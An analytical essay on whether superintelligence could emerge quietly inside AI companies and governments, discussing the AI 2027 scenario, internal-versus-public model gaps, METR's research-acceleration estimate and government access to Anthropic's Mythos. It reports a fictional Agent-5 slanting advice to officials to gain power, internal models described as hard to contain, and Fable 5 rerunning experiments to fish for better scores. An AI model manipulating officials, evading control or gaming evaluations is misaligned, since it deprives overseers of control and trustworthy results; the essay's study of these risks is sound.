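# Could superintelligence arrive quietly, inside AI companies and governments, before the public is told?

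## What would a quiet transition to superintelligence look like?

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. No developer has announced such a system. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that these two leading American companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though none is yet superintelligent. In a quiet transition, a system would become superintelligent without the public knowing that superintelligence existed, or without the public knowing how capable it was.

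When an AI company finishes a model, its own staff start using it. Outsiders get it some months later, get a weaker version, or never get it. If AI went from human level to far beyond it before outsiders had access, the public would learn of it late, perhaps only from its effects.

### The terms

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, which their developers train on data rather than program line by line. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence at the time. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use.

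Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which only the developer has access to the model. The wider definition also covers a company that sells a weak version of a model and keeps working with the strong version. In a restricted release, which falls between internal deployment and a public launch, the developer gives access only to selected organisations, such as security teams or government agencies.

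Much of the literature speaks of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans across the board. Superintelligence lies well beyond that. (It also has nothing to do with the label "Super Intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to use for AI in general, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).)

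Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. If each improved model speeds up work on the next, the result could be a period of very fast progress called an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this loop recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry and had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly that summer. He was arguing for a slowdown, but he is also one of the few people who can watch the process from inside.

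### Where the question came from

The idea got its current form in 2025, largely from Daniel Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo wrote a blog post that forecast several years of AI progress rather well, joined OpenAI, and split dramatically from the company in mid-2024. Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit, whose team published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story of the near future, in April 2025. A New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), quoted Kokotajlo's prediction that AI agents would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

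Kokotajlo discusses the secrecy problem separately in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before 2030. The scenario below is what he expects to happen if nobody acts to change it.

In one scenario, a company keeps the existence of AGI secret for some months. Its leadership, its security staff and a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company know what the newest systems can do. The leaders try to prolong the secrecy while using their AI systems to automate research and build stronger ones. They bring in the White House. A few dozen people are left to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports and decides which warnings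 to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks developing AGI this way would be dangerous and wrong.

Secrecy in this scenario is selective. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows, and compares the case with the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. He adds that the forecast would fail if training AGI required something inherently hard to conceal, such as constant learning from millions of customer conversations.

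Writing about governance the same year, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety group Apollo Research, argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. Its voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, was ready in late 2022 but not public until early 2024. These are ordinary product delays, but they show that a long gap between development and release can occur without controversy.

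### Who finds out when in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with permission, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario is unusually specific about who knows what. In January 2027, 200 company researchers, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies have full knowledge of Agent-2. Only 10 of the researchers work on alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend.

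| Date in the story | Strongest system at OpenBrain | Who learns what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress | The inner group of 250, and the spies |
| February | Agent-2 | The National Security Council and the Defense Department get a presentation; China steals the model |
| May | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | The President and advisers have seen an early version; most of the government has not |
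| July | Agent-3 | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells the public Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model |
| October | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | The public and Congress hear of it through a leak |
| December | Agent-5 | Senior legislators, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to it |

OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the institute is still uninformed in May.

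In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the October leak is a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn of misalignment, meaning that Agent-4 pursues aims they did not intend. Congress responds with subpoenas, and allied governments discover that the models Washington had shown them were obsolete. *AI 2027* places superintelligence in December, so the public hears about AGI about five months earlier, in July, and about Agent-4 about two months earlier. Even the best-known story of a quiet transition is therefore not fully secret. The leak makes little difference in one of the story's two endings, where a joint committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and the company announces that it has added safeguards.

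None of this is evidence that events will go this way. The authors' own median dates for a superhuman programmer ranged from 2028 to 2030, and they warned that their forecast was much less certain for the years after 2026. By July 2026, the group was campaigning to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### Four degrees of quiet

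"Quiet" covers several different situations, and the evidence that could bear on them differs too.

A transition is quietest when the system's existence is secret, as Agent-4's is until the leak. Stix and colleagues cite press reporting of a modest real case. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model that was as capable. Evidence for this degree of secrecy can only be indirect, because nobody can point to a secret that is still intact. It has to come from estimating how many people would need to keep the secret and whether the chips, the money or the results would reveal it.

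More often, outsiders know that a system exists but not what it can do. This was roughly the situation in late 2026. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results, as Mills recounts. Everyone could see that stronger models existed, but only insiders knew how good they were at anything else, such as AI research or persuasion. The evidence is most direct in this case, because outsiders can compare models after release, read what companies disclose and, in some cases, send in evaluators.

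A developer may also say what a system can do but restrict who may use it. In the December chapter of the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-5 advises the most powerful people in Washington while everyone else gets lesser products. This is not strictly a quiet transition if the public knows what the system can do. But people without access have to trust the developer's description, and they learn rather little if it covers only last month's version. Restricted releases and government contracts tend to leave records, so this degree of quietness is the easiest to document.

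Finally, people may see the effects without knowing the cause. Agent-5, for example, designs software that sells across government, business and the media, and it slants its advice to officials to gain influence. People notice that politics and the economy are changing. A few suspect Agent-5 of gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence and nobody listens. The relevant evidence is any case in which an unreleased model did something conspicuous, and how long outsiders took to trace it to the model. This record will always be too reassuring because it omits the cases nobody traced.

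A system can move from one of these states to another, and can be in different states for different audiences. In the story, by May 2027, the President has seen a version of Agent-3, the British government has not, and the Chinese government still has a source inside the company.

### Two routes, and how they join

A quiet transition could happen inside a company or a government. A company could train a superintelligent system, use it internally for AI research and tell nobody outside. Employees, investors and perhaps a regulator would be in a position to disclose it. A government agency could also build its own system or get exclusive access to a company's model. If that programme were classified, the people in a position to disclose it would be legislators and inspectors with security clearances.

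Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect the company route to turn into the government one. Executives with something to hide gain by telling the White House and no other part of the government. If they keep the President ignorant and an employee blows the whistle, the White House might be alarmed and shut the project down. A President who has already heard the executives' case and agreed to help protect the technology from China is more likely to treat that employee as a traitor.

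In "AI 2027", the government and OpenBrain merge in small steps, none of which looks like nationalisation. The Defense Department signs a contract with OpenBrain in late 2026, which the company announces quietly. After the Chinese theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Security clearances for employees come next. After the October leak, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and tells the public it has brought a runaway company under control.

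A government can also make a company more powerful. In the story's more hopeful ending, as summarised by the AI Futures Project, the government combines the leading American AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources. Stix and colleagues set aside the possibility of a merger or soft nationalisation in a footnote, saying that many of their concerns about internal deployment would still apply afterwards. That seems right about the danger, but it is less clear for detection, because a government can classify information that a company can only keep confidential.

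### Why it needs no conspiracy

A quiet transition might require only fast progress and the usual wait before a release, without any plot to keep it secret.

"AI 2027" defines an AI research multiplier as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which automation does not speed up in the same way. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1).

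If the release delay stays at six months, the public is six months behind at the ordinary pace of progress. When overall progress runs five times faster, the same delay leaves the public about two and a half years behind, measured at the old rate, even though no one has decided to hide anything more. In September 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 raises the multiplier to about 50, or a year of algorithmic progress every week, so even a one-month delay would hide about four years of algorithmic progress. Multiplying this way overstates the gap over longer periods. AI 2027 predicts diminishing returns and eventually hard limits, so a multiplier of 100 might bring only weeks or months of extreme speed before progress levelled off.

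The delay before public release may grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists what a public launch requires: filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal and publicity work, and extra training in skills that AI research does not need, such as slide design. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Automated labour could presumably do some of it too, so Patel's expectation of a longer wait is more a guess about priorities than a measurement.

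Whether the transition would be quiet by default depends on how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence and how long a company normally waits before it releases a model. "AI 2027" puts nine months between the superhuman programmer, in March, and superintelligence, in December. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that the usual lag between a new capability and its announcement was three to nine months. With a nine-month lag, a company would reach superintelligence before the public had heard about the superhuman programmer. If the lag were three months, the public in December would be seeing September's system, which in this scenario is a superhuman researcher but not yet a superintelligence.

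The authors also thought that the year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If it took only ten weeks or so, almost any release schedule would conceal it. If it took five years, the public would see most of it a few months late, and hiding the last part would require a deliberate decision to stop releasing the best models. Mills found people at Anthropic and OpenAI already debating that decision, because future frontier models might be too dangerous to release.

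## How far ahead of public models are the models inside AI companies?

As of late 2026, the models inside AI companies are probably a few months ahead of public ones, judging by the few dates and test scores that have come out. People close to the companies describe a wider gap. How much a lead of a given number of months matters also depends on how fast the companies are progressing.

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies had put on sale. The sources said many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, and in internal tests the models had become difficult, possibly impossible, to contain or control.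 Mills also writes that internal models had not yet reached superintelligence.

People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some questioned whether to train new ones at all. One idea was that the companies would never release the models, but outsiders would benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the gap exists.

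Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't quantified. Someone frightened by a model also has more reason to talk to a journalist than someone who finds it a modest improvement. But their account differs from what was reported in 2025. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (Parikh, 2025), a post written to warn about hidden progress, said that AI companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. If that was right in 2025 and Mills's sources are right now, the gap has opened in less than two years.

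### Known delays

Companies rarely say when their staff began using a model, so most of the delays below are minimums. The entries for Model 2 and Model 4 come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the AI evaluation group METR based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. The assessment's appendix lists four unreleased models, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

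| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company | Delay for the public | Documented or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | From about September 2022 | Public in March 2023 | About six months | Length documented; starting month inferred from it |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Before April 2026 | Selected organisations in April; Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June | At least two months | Release dates documented; earlier internal use inferred |
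| Updated Fable and Mythos models (Anthropic) | Before September 2026 | Start of September | Unknown | Only the release documented |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | At least three months | Training date documented; internal use inferred |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | Trained in September and October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | Some weeks so far | Training date documented; internal use inferred |
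| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Before 28 September 2026 | None; OpenAI shelved the October release | No end date | Shelving documented; internal use beyond testing inferred |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 6 October 2026 | Apparently unreleased on 24 November | At least seven weeks | Date of its results documented; continued non-release inferred |

The public can get a model before it gets all of the model's abilities. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so customers still couldn't use Fable 5 for those requests. In September, OpenAI promised to release its Astra model broadly but limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

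The internal-public gap depends on how long the public waits for any model as capable as the internal one, and a list of launch dates gives only a rough idea of that. The GPT-6.1 Astra entry looks like the most extreme but may matter least. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. OpenAI never released it, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public may well have got something as good within two months. METR's list contains an even clearer case, a model that Anthropic trained in 2022 and never released (probably the one an employee later compared to ChatGPT), which does not mean the public is four years behind.

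### A gap measured in points

METR's appendix also allows a more direct comparison on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 新智元 reports that Model 4 scored 178.6, against 174.5 for the public Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1.

The growth in the company's past scores can be used to convert a lead of 4.1 points into time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, puts the growth in Anthropic's scores at 15.5 points a year before the release of Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. The lead is therefore about seven weeks of progress at the newer rate, or a little over three months at the older one. Measured against Mythos 5.1 instead, the lead is two and a half months at the newer rate and nearly five at the older one.

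That is much less dramatic than "far more powerful". Mills's sources may have meant later models, since they spoke weeks after METR finished. The index could also understate the lead. 新智元 remarks that Model 4 had nearly saturated the existing tests, and once a model gets nearly everything right, a better model can't score much higher. An average over many subjects also hides large leads in single ones. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview, then open only to selected organisations, around seven months ahead of trend.

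Based on the only public scores, one company's internal models appear to be two to five months ahead of public models in general, and may be further ahead in particular fields. OpenAI has not published comparable scores for the models that produced its mathematical results.

### What the proofs show

A company can publish results from a model it keeps hidden. Mathematical proofs are the most useful kind, because anyone competent can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that found it.

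On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed, made with an unreleased Claude. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system from an organisation called PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture from 2008, and had the proof by the third day. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. An internal model found a bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space. Computer proof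 checkers accepted a formal version.

Each of these results shows that a hidden model existed by a certain date and had at least a certain level of ability. That level is high, since generations of the best mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis. To settle it, a model has to find new ideas and sustain a long, coherent argument, which it can't do just by being tuned to a benchmark or remembering the answer. At least some of that ability probably carries over to AI research, much of which is mathematical.

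It is harder to say how much skill in mathematics carries over to other work. A model that proves famous theorems could be mediocre at a good deal of office work. Mathematics gives an AI system unusually clear feedback, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. Running a company, persuading a hostile audience or choosing a research programme provides nothing as clear. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six public models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

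The proofs are also a selection of successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in a newsletter that October. The model made headway on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but a reader who saw only the 722 manuscripts would not know that the model made no headway on most of the problems it was given.

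To measure the gap, someone would have to give the best public model the same problems, with as much computing time and as much help from mathematicians, and count how many it solved. Without that comparison, the results show that very strong hidden models exist, but not how much stronger they are than public ones.

### From a delay to a gap

The internal-public gap can be written as a product:

gap = delay × pace

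The delay is the time between a model's completion and the day the public gets something equally capable. The pace is the speed of progress during that time, relative to ordinary progress. Multiplying the two gives the gap between internal and public models, in months of ordinary progress. A three-month delay produces a three-month gap at the ordinary pace, and a fifteen-month gap if research runs five times as fast.

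If the pace of research changes during the delay, the gap depends on the average pace. For example, if research speeds up steadily from the ordinary pace to five times that over the three months, it averages three times the ordinary pace, and the gap at the end is nine months of ordinary-pace progress.

The formula gives the gap on the day of a release. The gap then grows until the next release, because the internal model keeps improving while the best public model stays the same. The figures below assume a three-month delay and a new public model every three months.

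| Pace of progress | Gap on release day | Gap just before the next release | Jump the public sees at each release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary) | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 15 months | 30 months | 15 months |

The last column shows why the same progress can look smooth inside a company and sudden outside it. Even at five times the ordinary pace, a researcher who uses each week's version sees a series of small improvements, while a customer sees nothing for three months and then more than a year's progress at once. Replying to a reader who doubted that AI would advance in jumps, Parikh argues that usefulness can rise continuously inside the companies and in jumps outside them, as long as capabilities accelerate and the time between releases stays the same.

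The reader was only partly persuaded, objecting that a predictable acceleration might not feel like a jump, and that a better model need not be proportionately more useful because extra intelligence often brings diminishing returns. The second objection is a good one, since fifteen months of progress on an index might change one profession completely and be barely noticeable in another. Companies could also release more often as they speed up, which would make the jumps smaller, but it wouldn't reduce the gap on release day unless the delay also got shorter.

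### How fast is research going?

The answer depends on the pace, and the figure of 5 is so far only an assumption. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to measure the pace.

METR's evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

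The published part of the case is based on Anthropic's capability index. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

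METR had better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the strongest evidence for themselves.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project built on that guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling multiplicatively gives nearly the same number, 2^0.8 = 1.74, and the same calculation with METR's outer figures gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4.) The 1.7 estimate placed Anthropic five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than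 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

#### What a doubling requires

A doubling implies that the researchers are working much faster. Cotra (2026) calculates the speedup in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra speed. Suppose algorithms usually contribute *s* to progress and computing power contributes *c*. To double the total, algorithms must contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is three times their usual contribution if *c* equals *s*, and two and a half times if *c* is half of *s*. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of AI's share is uncertain.

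Better algorithms need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which output grows with the square root of each, so doubling output with the same computers takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace for months takes even more labour. Cotra settles on about 10 times the labour, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

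Similar reasoning has produced different estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double overall progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses fivefold, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing, or around fortyfold. Redwood was very sceptical of that, and METR's result makes it less plausible still, because both could be right only if staff had become around forty times as productive, far more than Anthropic had observed.

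In its public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was less than twofold, but in the private version it said a speed-up above twofold was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

#### Two tests that point the other way

In two careful tests, AI could not manage a research project by itself, which suggests that it is not yet doing most of the work of AI research.

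*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently invented. In the human method, which neither model had seen, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down. Correcting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

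Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still failed to match it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus credits for experiments. The agents did all of the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

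The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed directions much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them, but the researchers did not consider either paper borderline.

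#### Which pace to believe

These results are more compatible with METR's than they first appear. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could replace researchers, while METR measured how fast a company moves when it has both researchers and AI. Suppose a researcher spends nine-tenths of the working week on engineering and the rest on deciding what to try. If AI made the engineering instantaneous, the researcher would get through ten times as much work, which is also Cotra's estimate, even if the AI had no research judgment.

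By the same arithmetic, once the engineering takes no time, the tenth of the work that humans do sets the limit, and further gains have to come from AI that can choose good questions and abandon bad ones. A lasting rise from 2 to 5 would probably need that kind of judgment, which the agents in these tests lacked. Lifland and colleagues still expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but these extend a curve that has lately been steep, and nobody has shown when it will flatten.

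A pace of about 2 is therefore the best figure for Anthropic in late 2026, and there is no comparable public assessment of OpenAI or Google. At that pace, a three-month delay hides around six months of ordinary progress, or between four and nine on METR's wider range. "Ordinary" was already fast. The best score on the public version of the index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, as Epoch AI found. By the standards of 2022 and 2023, when GPT-4 spent its six months in house, a three-month delay at Anthropic now hides nearly a year. (That multiplies trends from two different indices, so it is only a rough guide. With the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, it would be eight months.)

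The evidence against a faster pace comes from tests that lag behind the companies' newest models, because outsiders can usually test only what companies have released, and good tests take months. When Epoch AI published its result, Fable 5 had been on sale for exactly four months, and Anthropic had since trained at least two stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even the public models' research skills are getting harder to measure. If progress were running at twice the ordinary pace, a four-month-old finding would miss the equivalent of eight months of ordinary progress. At five times the pace, it would miss twenty months' worth, and an intelligence explosion could be well under way while the newest published tests still showed agents failing at research.

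## What have governments used before the public could?

In the spring of 2026, American and British agencies were using a model that Anthropic had declined to sell to the public. The company chose to give it to them, which put them weeks or months ahead of everyone else. The American record suggests that the government had not built a stronger model itself. There is too little public information to say whether China's government had.

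### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted release to people who defend software. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for security flaws in software they own or share. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

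Anthropic held the model back because it thought the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the flaws in all three by the time of the announcement.

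Many partners, including a number of large companies, had been using the frontier model for several weeks before its developer announced it. This is a small and fairly harmless example of organizations using advanced AI before the public is told about it.

### Which agencies had it

Anthropic named its eleven partners but not the other 40 or so organisations. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, was using Mythos Preview. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute. The public therefore learned that the NSA was using the model within twelve days of its announcement, but nobody has said when the NSA started.

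The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had recently blacklisted Anthropic. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using Anthropic's software in their defence work. It was still defending that decision in court while the NSA used Anthropic's best model. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cites one official as saying that every agency except the Defense Department wanted Anthropic's tools.

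Two days after the NSA story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have Mythos Preview. CISA helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, so it had perhaps the most obvious use for the model. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly trying the model out, and the Treasury was still negotiating.

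A spy agency already had the model while the White House was still discussing terms for other departments. Officials disagreed about whether to trust the company at all, and this seems to have led to many of the leaks. Kokotajlo expected something less messy, in which executives would confide in the White House and tell the rest of the government nothing.

The NSA's involvement deepened in the following weeks. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) relays a newspaper report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that they were teaching officials to use Mythos and building custom applications for offensive operations. Small Wars Journal treats the offensive use as unconfirmed, and no public account describes Mythos attacking a foreign network.

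The NSA had Mythos Preview from 19 April, at least seven weeks before the public got the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June. If AI progress is running at twice the ordinary pace, as METR estimates, those seven weeks equal a little over three months of ordinary progress. The public waited longer for help with hacking, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of that work. In October, Anthropic was still reserving its more advanced hacking capabilities for security professionals who qualified.

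But other companies were catching up. Weeks after the April announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos, and by June Anthropic itself was citing GPT-5.5 as a widely available model. If a rival's product counts as a substitute, the NSA's advantage over the public was small and short-lived.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

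On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release. The Economist quoted him, and social media users soon presented the quotation as confirmation that the NSA had been breached, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

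An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a joint test of the Mythos model on classified government systems through Project Glasswing. KIRO 7 carried the report as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The model found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it and get from there to something worth stealing.

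Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, later posted that an official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The official described the work as red-teaming, an authorised attack on one's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Joshi regretted quoting Warner without a caveat. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

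Everyone who passed this story on had a reason to slant it. Warner wanted mandatory testing, and an alarming result helped his case. Officials who look after classified systems would rather not publicize that a commercial product can get into them. But nobody has denied that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some of the government's most secure systems, which is impressive even in the official's milder account.

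Much else is unknown, including which systems the testers tried, whether the model got into any of them, how long a skilled human team would have needed, and whether anyone has fixed the flaws. The most important unknown is probably how much access the model started with. Classified networks don't connect to the public internet, so the testers must have given the model a way in or copies of the software to study. Either would have spared it much of the work a foreign hacker has to do. The model was probably Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had unveiled its successor, Mythos 5, only two days before the hearing.

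The public heard about this exercise because a senator mentioned it briefly while arguing for something else, and the version that spread fastest was wrong. Anonymous officials corrected it more than a week later. If news of a much stronger system came out this way, people might learn early that it existed but have very little idea what it could do.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, it received a government directive to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

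Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Straight Arrow describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on hardware.

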